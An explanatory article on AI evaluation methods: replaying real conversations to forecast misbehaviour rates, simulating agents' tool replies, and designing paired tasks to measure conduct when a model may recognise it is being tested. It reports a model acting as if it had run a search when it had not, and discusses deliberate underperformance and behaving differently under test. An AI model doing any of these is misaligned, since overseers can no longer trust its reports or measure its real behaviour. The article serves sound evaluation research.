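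The replayed conversations came close to real use, but the conditions were favourable because GPT-5.2 was continuing conversations it had started itself. A new model has to continue an older model's conversation and might notice that the earlier replies don't sound like its own.

Replay also lets developers forecast how often a new model will misbehave and check the forecast after release. For kinds of misbehaviour whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the forecasts predicted the direction of change correctly 84% of the time. But for GPT-5.4, they were no more accurate overall than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue. The worst error was in forecasting how often a model would use the web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2. They attribute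 most of their largest errors to differences between the replay software and the live product.

Agents are harder to replay, because their next steps depend on files and services that have changed since the original session. Letting an unreleased model act on the live versions could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had GPT-5.4 simulate the tools' replies. To make the replies more realistic, they gave it the original session, a copy of the code from the time, past tool replies, and read-only access to network services.

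The test used sessions in which OpenAI employees worked with Codex, a programming agent. One copy of GPT-5.4 simulated how a session continued, and another had to tell the real continuation from the simulated one. With all this help, the simulated continuation fooled the judge 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected if it couldn't tell them apart. Without the help, the figure was 11.6%. The result is encouraging, but the same model wrote and judged the simulated replies, so it may have overlooked flaws that a different model would notice.

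Replaying past conversations will probably miss rare failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. Developers still need invented tests for these failures, even if models recognise them as tests.

Outside evaluators rarely have access to a company's conversations. When Williams and colleagues used WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024, their forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when they used recent private data. The WildChat forecasts are accurate enough to be useful for chat, but Williams and colleagues didn't test a public substitute for agents' sessions.

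### Ability tests and conduct tests

GPT-5.2 identified ability tests as easily as alignment tests, but recognition probably affects the two differently. An ability test measures what an agent can do when it tries. If the agent tries equally hard in a test and in real use, recognising the test makes no difference to its score. The score becomes misleading if the agent deliberately underperforms or uses its knowledge of the test to find a shortcut.

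A conduct test measures what an agent chooses to do, such as whether it asks for permission when nobody seems to be checking. Recognising the test can directly change that choice, so recognition is a greater threat to this kind of test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* reports that one outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation.

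Many practical tasks test both ability and conduct. In a refund task, finding the right order and calculating the right amount mostly test ability, while verifying the customer's identity and waiting for her consent partly test conduct. A developer can write two versions of each task that differ only in clues that it is a test, such as a customer called "Test User" or an order number of 12345, and report the ability and conduct results separately.

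With 400 independent trials of each version and a pass rate of about 90%, a difference of less than about 4 points could easily be chance. If the agent verifies identity much less often without the clues, the lower rate is the better guide to how it will behave with real customers. If the rates are the same, those clues made no measurable difference, but the agent may have recognised both versions as tests from something else.
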